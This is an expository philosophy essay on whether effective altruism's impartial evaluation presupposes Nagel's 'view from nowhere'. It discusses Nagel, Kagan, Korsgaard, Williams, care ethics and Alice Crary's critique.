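# The "View from Nowhere" Charge against Effective Altruism's Impartial Evaluation

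## What Nagel meant by the view from nowhere

Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of finding and acting on the ways of helping others that do the most good with given resources. A review of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* traces the movement back to two charity evaluators of the mid-2000s, GiveWell and Giving What We Can, and adds that it later took in animals as well. Its critics, chiefly the philosopher Alice Crary and the feminist writer Carol J. Adams, say that comparing good deeds this way presupposes a standpoint with no perspective. They say that nobody can occupy such a standpoint, and that nobody could see what matters morally from it.

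Much of the dispute concerns consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, writes that EA started as an application of consequentialism, though some of its advocates hold that one can be an effective altruist without being a consequentialist. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, names the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill as EA's founders and describes longtermism as an outgrowth of their programme. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future, above all by preventing human extinction, is a moral priority of our time.

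Adams takes the phrase "view from nowhere" from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1986 book of that title. Nagel used it for something people can do to a limited extent, and much of the book is about where the limit lies. Critics of all sorts now use the phrase as a term of abuse.

### Stepping back

An earlier version of the book's chapters on value and ethics appeared in Nagel's three Oxford lectures, *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979), which treat objectivity as a method of understanding. To understand some part of the world more objectively, a person steps back from her present view of it and forms a new conception that includes her, her old view and that view's relation to the world. The old view then counts as an appearance, which the new one may confirm or correct. She can then step back from the new view in the same way.

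Physics is the great success of this method. People first notice that their perceptions come from things acting on their bodies. They then realise that the properties responsible also act on other things and can exist when nobody perceives anything, so the true nature of these properties need not resemble the way they look. Finally, they try to conceive of that nature without reference to how it appears to humans or any other perceiver. The resulting conception leaves out colours and smells and keeps a structure that a rational creature with quite different senses could also understand.

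Nagel thinks it is a mistake to take this for the whole of reality, because the points of view that physics leaves out exist too. Even a very complete theory of a cockroach's sense of taste would not tell us exactly how scrambled eggs taste to the cockroach. An objective conception is therefore false unless it includes an admission that it is incomplete. Nagel applies this to ethics as well, where he thinks there are some values that nobody can understand neutrally and some that an outsider cannot grasp even by sympathy. Bernard Williams observed in *A Passion for the Beyond*, his London Review of Books review of the book, that objectivity for Nagel is a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist and others do not.

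To explain how anyone could take the view from nowhere, Nagel says that each person contains an "objective self" that apprehends the world from no point of view and looks out through the eyes of a particular human being as if through a window. This claim is bolder than it needs to be, and readers may well doubt it, but the procedure behind it is modest. A person treats their own experiences as data, on a par with what they learn of other people's, and asks what the world must be like to appear to each person as it does. The person doing this still has a body, a history and a location, and gets all the data through them.

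When we step back to consider value, we arrive at new reasons and motives rather than new beliefs. Some of the reasons we started with survive, some turn out to be mere appearances, and we may find others that we had missed. An obvious worry is that none will survive, because nothing matters from far enough away. Nagel grants that someone with only a conception of the world from nowhere could not tell whether anything had value. But nobody is in that position, because our data include the fact that things appear valuable to particular people, including ourselves. Nagel says that anyone who wants an outside view of the world has to start from inside it, and he thinks the same holds for ethics. This already differs from the standpoint that EA's critics describe, since on Nagel's account an inquirer who had never experienced anything as mattering would learn nothing about value.

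Nagel also does not think of values as odd objects that a sufficiently detached observer would spot. He writes in his 1986 book that we hope to discover "just the truth about what we and others should do and want" (quoted in Sedivy 2009, *Nagel*).

### Reasons for anyone and reasons for someone

Detachment leaves open what kind of reasons we will find. Nagel distinguishes two kinds, using Derek Parfit's terms. An agent-neutral reason is one that anyone has, such as a reason to want a pain to stop. An agent-relative reason is one that must be stated with reference to the person who has it, such as a reason to keep one's own promise. *The Reasons We Can Share* (Korsgaard 1993) illustrates the difference with happiness. If the reason is agent-relative, any agent has a reason to promote *her own* happiness, so I have a reason to promote mine and you have a reason to promote yours, but neither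 of us needs to care about the other's. If it is agent-neutral, any agent has a reason to promote *any person's* happiness, so each of us has a reason to promote both.

Nagel warns against taking "agent-relative" to mean "subjective". An outsider can see that Jones has a reason to want something that is in Jones's interest, and that Smith, who would lose by it, has the same kind of reason to want the opposite. Both reasons are objective in Nagel's sense because people other than Jones and Smith can understand them.

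Nagel's case for agent-neutral reasons begins with an example of several people in hospital with severe burns after a fire. One of them says he understands how his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and how his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one, but he wonders how the neighbour's pain could give *him* any reason to want the neighbour to have it. Nagel calls the question crazy. On his view, the neighbour's pain is just as awful, and that gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

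Nagel admits that he is handicapped in arguing that pain is bad whoever feels it, because he finds it self-evident. He argues that anyone who thinks pain is bad only for its owner must say that I have a reason to take an aspirin for my headache, but that there is no reason for me to have one, which is at least a very peculiar thing to believe about oneself. Pain also differs from a personal project. People do not decide to want their burns to stop hurting, or have to be taught to want it, so an outsider can see that the pain is bad without sharing their values. Nagel does not offer this as a proof, since it remains logically possible that burns are bad only for the people who have them, but he thinks the burden of argument falls on whoever says so.

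The consequences are demanding. If you and a stranger are both injured and you have one dose of painkiller, you should give it to the stranger if their pain is much worse than yours. The only reason is the relative severity of the two pains. This example strongly favors effective altruism's impartial evaluation.

If I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, I have a reason to practise. That reason may be as strong as my reason for wanting a headache to go away, yet other people have very little reason to care whether I practise. Nagel's explanation, which he calls rough, is that we adopt some desires, while others simply come over us. An ambition gets its value from the place a person has given it in their life. From outside, we can recognise that person's perspective and see the reasons that arise within it, but we can't make those reasons our own without adopting the ambition. Nagel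 says one would have to be "deranged" to think it mattered impersonally whether he could play all the Beethoven sonatas by heart.

He makes two exceptions. Frustration is painful and success is pleasant, so a stranger has a slight reason to hope that the pianist does well. The background conditions for pursuing any ambition (liberty, opportunity, health, food and life itself) also have agent-neutral value. This second exception matters a good deal for EA because malaria nets and cash transfers supply these conditions, and a donor can value them without any view about which ambitions the recipients should pursue.

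The last of the three cases concerns what we may do to people. Your car has crashed on a lonely road in winter and your passengers are badly hurt. At the only house nearby, a frightened old woman locks herself in the bathroom, leaving you alone with her small grandchild. There is a car in the garage, but you cannot find the keys. She might tell you where they are if you twisted the child's arm outside the bathroom door. If only outcomes counted, the choice would be easy, since a twisted arm is a minor evil compared with your friends not reaching a hospital, but hardly anyone finds it easy.

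Nagel locates the problem in what you aim at. If you twist the child's arm in order to cause pain, you must twist harder if the child doesn't scream. The child's reason for begging you to stop is your reason for continuing, so you are "swimming head-on against the normative current". An outside comparison of states of the world favors twisting the arm, but from your own standpoint you would be doing something terrible. Nagel doesn't claim that the second consideration always wins, and he isn't certain that reasons of this sort exist. Sedivy reports that in the 1986 book Nagel still regards the choice between the detached and personal standpoints as a true dilemma, and doubts that we can reasonably hope to overcome it.

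### Over-objectification

If Nagel is right, these cases all show that a person who steps back as far as possible will sometimes miss a reason that exists. He calls the mistake over-objectification, which means assuming that the most detached account of a subject must be the true and complete one. Physicalists make this mistake about the mind when they suppose that whatever physics leaves out is unreal, and consequentialists make it about ethics when they suppose that I have a reason to do something only if everyone has a reason to want it done. Nagel finds no support for the aim of removing perspective from value as far as possible.

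Nagel agrees in part with both sides of the later quarrel over EA. Like effective altruists, he holds that a stranger's agony gives me a reason to act, and that I can see this by abstracting from who I am. But he also holds, as their critics do, that some values can't be seen from that standpoint, and that a morality made up only of agent-neutral reasons leaves something out. He also worries about how much such a morality would demand of the giver. The New York Review of Books' review of the book explained this worry through famine relief: the misery in the world seems to make a strong case for devoting one's entire life to it, which for most of us would wreck our chances of doing most of what we care about. Nagel hoped that institutions such as the state could take over much of the impersonal work and so protect private life from what he called the "ravenous" claims of impersonal good.

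Nagel does not fully support either side, however. He suspects that a morality with plenty of room for personal interests may be selfishness in disguise. He also suggests, in passing, that there may be something wrong with deliberately preventing a good to bring about a greater one. His example is someone who resists improving the condition of the poor because it might make them less angry and delay the revolution. That suggestion is a problem for anyone who objects to charity because it props up a bad system.

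### Two answers to Nagel

Shelly Kagan, who earned his doctorate under Nagel, examined the lectures in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?* (1984). Most of us believe that morality lets us pursue our own projects even when we could do more good by dropping them. Kagan asks what justifies this permission, and does not accept that the strength of the intuition is enough.

Kagan thinks Nagel does not explain at all why the pianist's ambition gives other people no reason to help. Nagel says that an outsider can recognise the ambition without accepting its reasons. Kagan replies that this only means I do not share desires I do not share, and it does not follow that they give me no reason to help. Perhaps playing the Beethoven sonatas would have no value if nobody wanted to play them. But once somebody does, everyone may have some reason to wish that person success. Nagel makes this idea look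 silly by treating agent-neutral value as if it had to be value a thing has in itself, whether or not anybody wants it.

Sacrifice raises a further puzzle. Suppose the pianist may keep practising because the reason to practise outweighs the reason to spend those hours earning money for burn victims. Then a pianist who gives up the piano to help the victims acts against the stronger reason. Most people admire such a pianist, but Nagel's account makes it hard to see how the sacrifice could even be permissible. Kagan also finds David Heyd's and Samuel Scheffler's defences of the exception inadequate, and ends by suggesting that our intuition may be mistaken, rather than consequentialism.

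The criticism of the pianist passage is fair, and Nagel half concedes it when he remarks that the distinction is easier to believe in than to explain. But the demand for justification applies to his claim about pain too. There, Nagel said that we need no demonstration before believing the obvious, and consequentialists gladly agree. If that reply is acceptable for pain, it is not clear why a defender of the pianist may not use it as well. Kagan could answer that the claim about pain has survived scrutiny and the pianist's privilege has not, which fairly summarizes the state of the argument in 1984.

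Kagan adds that even if ambitions have no agent-neutral value, this only means that their fulfilment is not one of the goods to be promoted. It doesn't show that we may stop promoting the other goods. This bears directly on charity, because relief from pain is certainly one of them.

Christine Korsgaard thinks Nagel was wrong to divide reasons into agent-neutral and agent-relative ones at all, because the word "neutral" covers two different ideas. One, which she calls Objective Realism, is that suffering is bad independently of anyone's concerns, and its badness therefore gives everyone a reason. The other, Intersubjectivism, which she prefers, is that values begin as the concerns of particular people and become reasons for others through the way people regard one another, so my pain is bad for everyone *because* it is bad for me. She thinks Nagel wavers between the two but on the whole leans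 towards the first.

The two views differ on whether value can be added across people. If value exists independently of whom it is good for, then two people's happiness is plausibly better than one's, and we can add. If everything good is good for someone, then I benefit from my happiness and you benefit from yours, but nobody benefits from the total. Korsgaard denies that the total as such is a value, and she points out that consequentialism depends on adding.

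Korsgaard then reworks Nagel's cases. People with ambitions do not usually think that their wanting something makes it worth doing. A scholar who hopes to write a good book on Kant thinks such a book would be good to have, and wants to be the one who writes it. A mountaineer asked why she climbs may describe the views, the fear and the physical limits, and you may come to see the point. Korsgaard argues that we should help other people with such ends out of respect for those people, whether or not we have first decided that the ends are valuable. She does not conclude that we must promote everyone's ambitions all the time. Particular claims to our help arise from nearness and urgent need.

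Korsgaard's best argument is that the child whose arm I twist plainly has standing to complain, so my reason not to twist it must belong to both of us. If the reason were agent-relative, it would be mine alone, like a climber's reason to go up Kilimanjaro, Nagel's example in the 1986 book. Others may think the climber irrational for staying at home, but they have no standing to complain. Nagel's theory has trouble accounting for the child's standing, and Korsgaard notes that it is no accident that his own explanation ends with a victim protesting to an agent.

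She gives up the easy comparison of numbers. A donor who can relieve either ten burn patients or a hundred will want to say that the hundred matter more, but her theory offers no quick way to justify this, because it holds that a sum of different people's good is good for nobody. Many readers will think this is too much to give up. But her position shows that people can treat strangers' suffering as a reason to act without supposing that things have value from no particular point of view, a possibility that both effective altruists and their critics sometimes overlook.

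### Where the critics' phrases come from

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had an earlier name for the standpoint that EA's critics have in mind. He wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that from "the point of view of the universe" no individual's good is more important than any other's. Sidgwick recommended this standpoint, as did Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who used the phrase as the title of their 2014 book. Nagel was less enthusiastic, and ended the third of his 1979 lectures by remarking that a general takeover of individual life from "the perspective of the universe" seems premature, "even if some saints or mystics can manage it".

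Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* criticises "the point of view of the universe", a phrase it traces through Singer back to Sidgwick. It also attacks a "god's eye" picture of moral reflection and an "Archimedean" view of it, named after the fixed point outside the earth from which Archimedes said he could move the earth. Crary argues that only people with the right sensibility can perceive values, and bases this argument on the work of Bernard Williams and a group of women philosophers at Oxford, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. The argument does not rest on Nagel, so whether his work succeeds does not settle whether it is sound. In feminist theory, the hostile use of such language has a separate source, Donna Haraway's essay "Situated Knowledges" (1988), which condemns the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere as a "god trick".

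All these phrases tend to conflate a claim about whose interests matter with a claim about how people find out what matters. The first claim, equal counting, is impartiality in the sense that the same benefit or harm counts the same whoever receives it. The second, detached knowledge of value, is that people can know what matters from a standpoint free of any particular person's feelings, upbringing or social position. Sidgwick's sentence states equal counting, while Crary objects to detached knowledge.

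A person may count everyone equally without claiming to know what matters from a detached standpoint, or the reverse. Suppose a nurse learned how bad burns are by being burned, or by years of sitting with people who were, and now gives the next dose to whichever patient is in the most pain. She counts her patients equally but claims no detached knowledge. Nagel's view is close to hers, since he thinks that the evidence for the badness of pain comes from the people who feel it. Sidgwick thought that calm reflection also supports egoism, the principle that each person should pursue their own greatest good, and he never managed to reconcile it with concern for everyone. Someone convinced only by the egoistic half of that reflection would be claiming detached knowledge of what matters without giving other people's good the same weight as their own.

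## Whether counting everyone equally leaves out personal ties

The nurse can easily count her burn patients equally because she is related to none of them. If one were her mother, most people would forgive her for going to her mother first, and some would think less of her if she felt no pull to do so. Critics of EA argue that anyone who counts everyone equally has to disregard such ties, along with much of what makes a life one's own. Most of them draw on an objection that Bernard Williams raised against utilitarianism, the kind of consequentialism that judges outcomes by total well-being.

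### Williams's integrity objection

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support. George can get a job researching chemical and biological weapons. He hates the idea, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. A utilitarian has to say that George should take the job. Williams objected most to the reasoning, in which George's lifelong opposition to these weapons counts as just one more source of satisfaction or distress, to be added to everyone else's.

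Jeff McMahan's *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016) explains why Williams thought counting everyone equally would alienate people from what matters most to them. From Sidgwick's point of view of the universe, my projects and attachments matter no more than yours, so they can have no privileged role in deciding how I should live. Williams thought that anyone who accepted this would give up everything that makes their life worth living. Nikhil Venkatesh reads the objection slightly differently, as a point about commitment. On this reading, a utilitarian can never promise to stand by a relative no matter what, because utilitarianism is the only thing they can commit to in that way.

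George's case is close to some of EA's early career advice. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, Amia Srinivasan reports that MacAskill used to think an altruist could ignore the harm done by a lucrative banking job, because somebody else would do the same harm anyway. He and his careers charity, 80,000 Hours, later backed away from this view, partly because an extra applicant may increase the number of bankers. That correction is about the labour market, so it would not have satisfied Williams.

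### The bereaved friend

In Srinivasan's example, you could spend a few hours consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for an effective charity. If you must always do the most good, you should go to work. A more relaxed effective altruist would let you stay, provided you do enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks this view still misunderstands the situation, because you should stay for the sake of your distressed friend, however much you have donated.

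Srinivasan sees the same mistake in MacAskill's account of visiting a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistula, an injury of childbirth. He hugged some of the patients, but later decided not to donate to the hospital's main charitable backer because other charities could do more with the money. He called it "arbitrary" that he had seen this particular problem up close. Srinivasan answers that we come by our friends and families just as arbitrarily, and that such accidents take on moral significance once we have built our lives around them. This is persuasive about friends and families, but less so about the hospital. Srinivasan suggests that even a fleeting hug might make a moral difference, but a woman with the same injury in a hospital MacAskill never visited could fairly object that her treatment shouldn't depend on where he happened to go.

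Nakul Krishna met effective altruists as a graduate student at Oxford and wrote about them in *Add Your Own Egg* (2016), an essay for The Point. He was happy to sign away a tenth of his income, but he would not let them tell him how to live. He grants that evidence may give him reason to reconsider what he cares about, but objects to the claim that he must care only about doing the most good. He writes that some people long to do that while others prefer their own point of view to the universe's, and he denies that the second group is irrational. Srinivasan's criticism is not an excuse to avoid giving either. Halfway through MacAskill's book, she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

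McMahan, a moral philosopher at Oxford, answered both of them. He complains that EA's philosophical critics repeat Williams's objections to utilitarianism without defending them, and argues that EA does not depend on utilitarianism. When Singer first argued for giving, in 1972, he started from the common intuition that it is wrong to walk past a drowning child to keep your clothes clean, and held that distance makes no difference. Peter Unger later reached a similar conclusion while disavowing any particular moral theory. Neither assumed that we must give everyone's well-being equal weight.

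McMahan's main argument is that if having your own life and projects can release you from the duty to save a stranger, it should also release you from the duty not to kill her, provided that killing her would matter as much to your projects as avoiding the rescue does. In a remark that Krishna quotes, Toby Ord argues similarly that morality can demand your life, because it would forbid you to kill a guard even if you had been falsely sentenced to death and could escape no other way. Ord adds that anyone who declines to save 1,000 people must think it permissible to value themselves more than 1,000 times as much as strangers.

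This is a good reply to someone who treats personal life as exempt from morality, but Srinivasan has an answer. She holds that what I do with my life matters as well as what happens because of it, and that killing a person is something I do in a way that failing to donate is not. Nagel's case of the twisted arm supports the same distinction. Her answer does little to excuse stinginess, since walking past the drowning child is also something a person does with their life. The first reader to comment on McMahan's article on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that he makes the critics sound as if they wanted to make room for private projects *against* the impartial demands of morality, which is not what most of them believe.

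### Singer's mother

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (Adams, Crary and Gruen, 2023) collects essays by philosophers, activists and other scholars, mainly on EA's influence on animal advocacy. The editors write in their introduction that effective altruists are committed to impartiality, giving no preference to some people over others, and that this conflicts with an ethics of care.

Care ethics began with the psychologist Carol Gilligan, who studied how women approach real moral dilemmas. She found that they seldom appealed to general principles and thought more about their conflicting responsibilities to family, friends, themselves and people further away. Stephanie Collins's *Care Ethics* (2018) explains that care ethicists recommend this approach to everyone. They want people to deliberate with sympathy and attention to the particular person in front of them, and they hold that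 some responsibilities we have to everybody are stronger toward people close to us. In Collins's example, a man never visits his lonely mother in a nearby rest home. Other residents may be just as lonely, but he has more reason to visit her.

Adams's chapter discusses Singer's own mother, on whose care he spent a large sum when she had Alzheimer's disease. In 1999 an interviewer asked how he could reconcile this with his philosophy, and Singer conceded that the care was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". The Washington Institute quotes him as saying that the matter was perhaps more difficult than he had thought, "because it is different when it's your mother".

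Adams thinks Singer was right to pay for his mother's care but wrong to disown the decision afterwards. In her view, his mother had cared for him, their lives were closely connected, and he was moved by an obligation to care for her that he could not account for within his theory. Adams suggests he could simply have said, "I care about my mother and have a responsibility to help her". *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, sums up her picture of Singer as a man trying to make ethical decisions by taking the view from nowhere.

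### The view from everywhere

The reviewer thinks this picture gets effective altruists' feelings backwards. One contributor to the book, pattrice jones, writes that EA encourages "a kind of calculating dispassion", but the effective altruists the reviewer knows react viscerally to anyone's suffering. They feel no less for their relatives than other people do, and more for strangers than most people do. On this account, they are trying to take "the view from everywhere". This is the impression of one person, who donates to charities that GiveWell recommends, but it describes a way to count everyone equally without being cold.

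The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues for "leveling-up impartiality", which means raising our concern for strangers. People often assume that an impartial person must instead care as little about their own children as the rest of us care about strangers. Chappell points out that as we get to know people, we tend to care more about them, and we discover features that make them worth caring about. Since they had those features before we met them, in his view the concern we feel for the people we know best is the appropriate one, and strangers merit it too.

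Someone who felt this way would still have to choose whom to help, because no one can relieve everybody's suffering. The reviewer argues that this is why a sympathetic person might try to maximise expected good. Singer, on the reviewer's account, would accept everything in Adams's suggested sentence and still have to weigh it against the other uses of the money. Collins also thinks that principles should sometimes overrule sympathy, as when nurses divide their time among patients. She even proposes a principle that Singer could have written: if an important interest is unfulfilled and you can fulfil it without sacrificing too much, you have a responsibility to do so. Antonin Broi's *Effective Altruism and Care Ethics* also finds the two approaches largely compatible.

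### How much a relative can count

The reviewer also argues that you may care vastly more about your family than about strangers and still have most reason to give, because a great good to strangers can outweigh a small good to your family even when strangers count for less. This defense of giving doesn't require counting everyone equally, so a donor can count a mother's pain for more than a stranger's.

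Singer's case shows how strongly counting everyone equally can weigh against personal ties. The reviewer, whose grandmother spent ten years in a nursing home, puts the average cost of care in the UK at £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years. By the reviewer's figures, effective altruists expect the same sum to prevent the deaths of fifty children, at £4,000 each. If paying for care did a mother as much good as survival does a child, her son would have more reason to give the money away, unless he gave her more weight than fifty strangers.

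But better care usually does much less for an old person than survival does for a child, so the weight has to be larger. Economists measure such benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of life in full health. In Srinivasan's summary of MacAskill's reasoning, a life saved is worth 36.5 QALYs on average, so fifty lives are worth 1,825. Suppose, for illustration, that the care raises the mother's quality of life by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 for five years. She gains 2 QALYs, and her son must weight them more than 900 times as heavily as a stranger's for the care to outweigh saving fifty lives. Even if the care raised her quality of life from 0 to 1 for all five years, he would need a weight of 365.

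On these numbers, a son should still give the money away if he counts his mother as equal to a hundred strangers, but should pay for her care if he counts her as equal to a thousand. Ord presented his figure of 1,000 as absurd, but many devoted sons and daughters act as if they accepted a similar figure.

Weaker personal ties are more easily outweighed by the good a donor could do elsewhere. MacAskill estimates that a pound can do a hundred times as much good in a poor country as in a rich one, so a donor would have to give neighbours' interests about a hundred times as much weight as strangers' to prefer a typical local cause. Another contributor to the 2023 book, Krista Hiddema, defends spending $600,000 to diagnose breast cancer in Esther, a companion pig. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, puts the cost of saving a child's life through GiveWell's top charities at about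 $5,000. At that price, $600,000 could save about 120 children.

### Love as a weight

In these sums, a reason to look after your mother is the same kind of thing as a reason to save a stranger, only stronger. The care ethicist Virginia Held would disagree. Collins reports her view that a child should honour their father because this particular father is worth honouring, for reasons one can give only by describing their relationship over the years. Leveling up leaves such reasons out. If my friend and the stranger next door have both just lost their husbands, and the stranger is just as lovable, the features Chappell points to give me equal reason to console either of them, yet I should be with my friend.

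Williams later described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, Williams says he has had "one thought too many". The objection would apply even more strongly to a man who first assigned a numerical weight to her survival.

Consequentialists can reply by distinguishing how we deliberate from what justifies our actions. Collins points out that someone who pulls a toddler out of a pond thinks only of the toddler, even if the full justification includes the value of human life. Similarly, you could comfort your friend without calculating anything, and an impartial theory could still explain why it is good for people to have friends like you. This refutes the idea that an effective altruist must make calculations at a friend's bedside, but it doesn't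 answer Held, whose claim is about justification.

Chappell's simpler reply is to leave special obligations alone. EA can be one project among many in a well-rounded life, and people may first meet their obligations to their families, provided these are limited, and then do as much good as they can with what they set aside for others. In *Overriding Virtue* (2019) he likewise applies impartiality only to beneficence, which need not be the whole of morality. On this view Singer had nothing to apologise for, and Adams's objection is to Singer's utilitarianism. Srinivasan had already objected that if effective altruists ask only that we help people more effectively, it is hard to see what new moral insight they offer. Chappell answers that he would call EA's core principles truisms if people did not neglect them so widely, which seems right.

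But £200,000 is a large obligation, and Chappell does not say where the limit falls. The reviewer would not think less of a family that saved fifty lives instead of helping one of its members, if the choice came up rarely. For rich people it comes up constantly, because saving a life costs so little. The reviewer concedes that this may be a problem for utilitarians, but adds that it is no less of a problem for care ethicists. When wealthy people look after their own circle, and that circle is mostly wealthy too, their partiality perpetuates inequality.

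In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Crary argues that McMahan, Singer and other defenders of EA have misread Williams. They take him to be urging people to protect their integrity even when that means doing the wrong thing, and then dismiss this as self-indulgence. Crary admits that this reading is common, and that critics of EA have rarely written precisely enough to rule it out. Her own objection is that people who reflect from a detached standpoint lose the means of recognising what matters morally. If she is right, giving a mother more weight hardly helps, because a person choosing the weights from that standpoint cannot recognise what matters morally about her.

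## Whether moral value can be seen from a detached standpoint

Crary's argument that moral value cannot be seen from a detached standpoint began with a dispute over funding for animal organizations. In February 2020 she attended a meeting on animal law and policy in Miami, where sanctuary managers, vegan educators and charity directors complained that donors who followed EA's principles had taken money away from some of them, and that fear of losing money had pushed others into work that did not suit their missions. Somebody proposed that they each write a letter to an effective altruist. Crary presented part of hers that June as a talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (Crary, 2020), and published a longer version the next year as *Against 'Effective Altruism'*.

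Crary calls her main argument the philosophical critique. It has four premises:

1. To say that one way of helping does the "most good", an evaluator must be able to compare values from no particular standpoint.
2. Values are objective, but only someone with a trained sensibility can recognise them.
3. An evaluator who tries to be detached therefore misses what matters morally, and reads in whatever moral position they already favour.
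4. Good outcomes are something that benevolent people aim at. They are not a measure, outside morality, of all right action.

Crary concludes that talk of doing the "most good" is confused, and that charity ratings which depend on it have no authority.

### Comparing goods from somewhere

Crary thinks effective altruists assume a detached standpoint when they tell donors to disregard who will receive the help, and when they give a single verdict on which option does the most good. MacAskill, for instance, uses QALYs to compare sparing ten people from AIDS with sparing a hundred from severe arthritis. Crary thinks such verdicts seem possible only to people who imagine a god's eye view of the consequences.

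But a doctor who had treated both diseases could make the same comparison. Like the burns nurse, she would count her patients equally and rely on what they had taught her. The QALY also depends on such knowledge, because health economists set its quality weights largely by asking people how much life they would give up to be free of a condition. People who have never had the condition may answer badly. That is a reason to find better informants, but it doesn't show that the comparison needs a view from nowhere.

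This reply relies on the difference between counting everyone equally and knowing what is valuable from a detached standpoint. Chappell does not draw that distinction in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*. He says only that EA requires the claim that more good is better than less, other things equal, which leaves open how anyone learns what is good. An informal reply on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closer to drawing the distinction. Bruers (2020) asked there, in *EA's abstract moral epistemology*, whether anyone understood Crary's talk, and one reader answered that a person can be an effective altruist with a common-sense idea of effectiveness and no abstract theory of moral knowledge.

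Crary also treats Singer's drowning child thought experiment as a product of the detached view. But readers can see that the child matters by imagining themselves at the pond, before they ask whether the child would matter less if the pond were further away.

### What a trained sensibility can see

Many philosophers assume that our feelings and upbringing tend to distort our view of the world, so anything real must be visible to someone who sets them aside. Foot, Murdoch and their Oxford colleague G. E. M. Anscombe doubted this. John McDowell continued their line of thought, and Crary wrote her doctoral dissertation, "The Role of Feeling in Moral Thought", under him.

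Condescension illustrates their point. A remark can really be condescending, and someone who hears it that way isn't imagining it. But no list of words and tones fits all and only condescending remarks, and someone who had never minded being talked down to would have trouble recognizing new ones. If all values are like this, people who set their responses aside can no longer see the values they were looking for.

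Crary does little in the article to show that values *are* like this. She points out that philosophers have disputed the opposing view for decades, suggests that it survives partly for ideological reasons, and infers that effective altruists should take the alternative seriously. They should, but the disputed view could still be right. One of the forum readers, who had studied philosophy, complained that the talk never explained what it means for values to be "woven into the fabric of reality", and the article explains it only a little better.

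Even if Crary is right, Nagel allowed that some values escape neutral understanding and still thought that everyone has reason to want a stranger's pain to stop. A person with a trained sensibility might well judge that relieving a hundred people is better than relieving ten. The burns nurse presumably knows better than most of us that the second patient's pain is as bad as the first's. Chappell's article doesn't discuss trained sensibilities, so this reply is not his. Crary could answer, as Korsgaard might, that one can see each patient's pain without seeing any total, but a hospital would still have to decide where to send its nurses.

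Crary says that effective altruists who find a good social programme to assess do so through "sheer luck", because their method gives them no way to recognise one. This assumes that they think exactly as they do in theory, which people seldom do. Someone who took up effective altruism after seeing film of caged hens has had the kind of response Crary considers necessary, whatever they later say about the point of view of the universe.

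Her warning that detached evaluators will read their own moral position into what they evaluate has more force. An economist who measures only income and health may feel neutral, but has already decided that dignity counts for less. But engaged observers have the same problem. Rachel McCrystal, a contributor to the 2023 book, writes that she would have taken in a goat named Fred "in a second", although his lifetime care would have cost tens of thousands of dollars. A campaigner who has spent time in hen sheds also knows animals well but might think the money should go to the hens, and they could not both be right.

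They could visit each other's animals, and Crary would presumably want them to. But neither can visit every hen, so at some point they have to ask how much their views depend on which animals they happened to meet. Asking this is the stepping back that Nagel described, and it doesn't require them to forget what they learned from Fred or the hens.

### Benevolence on a fixed budget

Crary takes her account of good outcomes from Foot's "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). Foot wrote that we find the goal of promoting good states of affairs "within morality, forming part of it, not standing outside it". Benevolence aims at other people's well-being and justice at giving people what they are owed, and the two can conflict.

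Suppose you owe your cleaner £500, and a malaria charity could do more good with the money. Many consequentialists would say that paying the cleaner leads to a worse outcome, at least if we ignore side effects, which makes it seem puzzling that you should pay. Crary denies that there is a puzzle. She argues that if justice requires you to pay, paying does not make things morally worse, because there is no scale of outcomes above both justice and benevolence on which giving to the charity scores higher. On her view, the morally best result is the one you get by acting rightly.

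This is the strongest part of the philosophical critique, and it counts against anyone who uses "the most good" as the measure of all right action. EA doesn't need the view that helping people more is always morally better, though Chappell admits to finding "a lot of appeal" in it. Once you have paid the cleaner, you may have another £500 that you want to spend on helping strangers. You still have to choose how to spend it, and Crary grants that talk of good states of affairs makes sense within benevolence.

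Chappell's published example is a 2016 objection by the head of Oxfam GB to applying EA to all the charity's programmes. Schooling costs more in South Sudan than in Bangladesh, so the head of Oxfam GB argued that the charity would have to abandon the South Sudanese children. Chappell supposes that the same money could educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Oxfam will abandon some children either way, and if it chooses South Sudan it abandons 900 more. He allows that critics might build an objection on fairness, but says they have yet to do so.

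Crary could also deny that the £500 is yours to be benevolent with. In a 2024 debate with Singer, Open to Debate's *Does the Effective Altruism Movement Get Giving Right?*, she complained that effective altruists start from the present distribution of wealth without asking whether it came about unjustly. If it did, rich donors may be paying a debt. Chappell answers in a footnote that people with no right to their fortunes have even more reason to give them away well rather than on a whim. Roger Crisp and Theron Pummer's *Effective Justice* (2020) adds that ways of reducing injustice also differ in cost-effectiveness, so a donor who cares only about justice must still choose among them. But the options could rank differently if judged by justice. A bankrupt, for example, generally has to share what is left among the creditors rather than give it all to the one who would benefit most.

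### The composite critique

The institutional critique, an older objection, holds that effective altruists favour simple measures with quick, countable results and neglect the institutions that keep causing the suffering. The philosopher Brian Leiter, who quoted *Against 'Effective Altruism'* on his blog, thought this was the decisive objection. Crary considers it the least threatening to EA because effective altruists have an answer to it.

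Brian Berkey, in "The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism" (2018), and Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, in "Activism", a book chapter of the same year, defend effective altruism (EA). By Crary's account, they concede that some effective altruists have relied too heavily on the kind of evidence randomised trials provide. But they say that EA, properly understood, calls for evaluating anything that has consequences, including collective efforts to change institutions. Sebo and Singer suggest using history and social, political and economic theory to assess what activists achieve.

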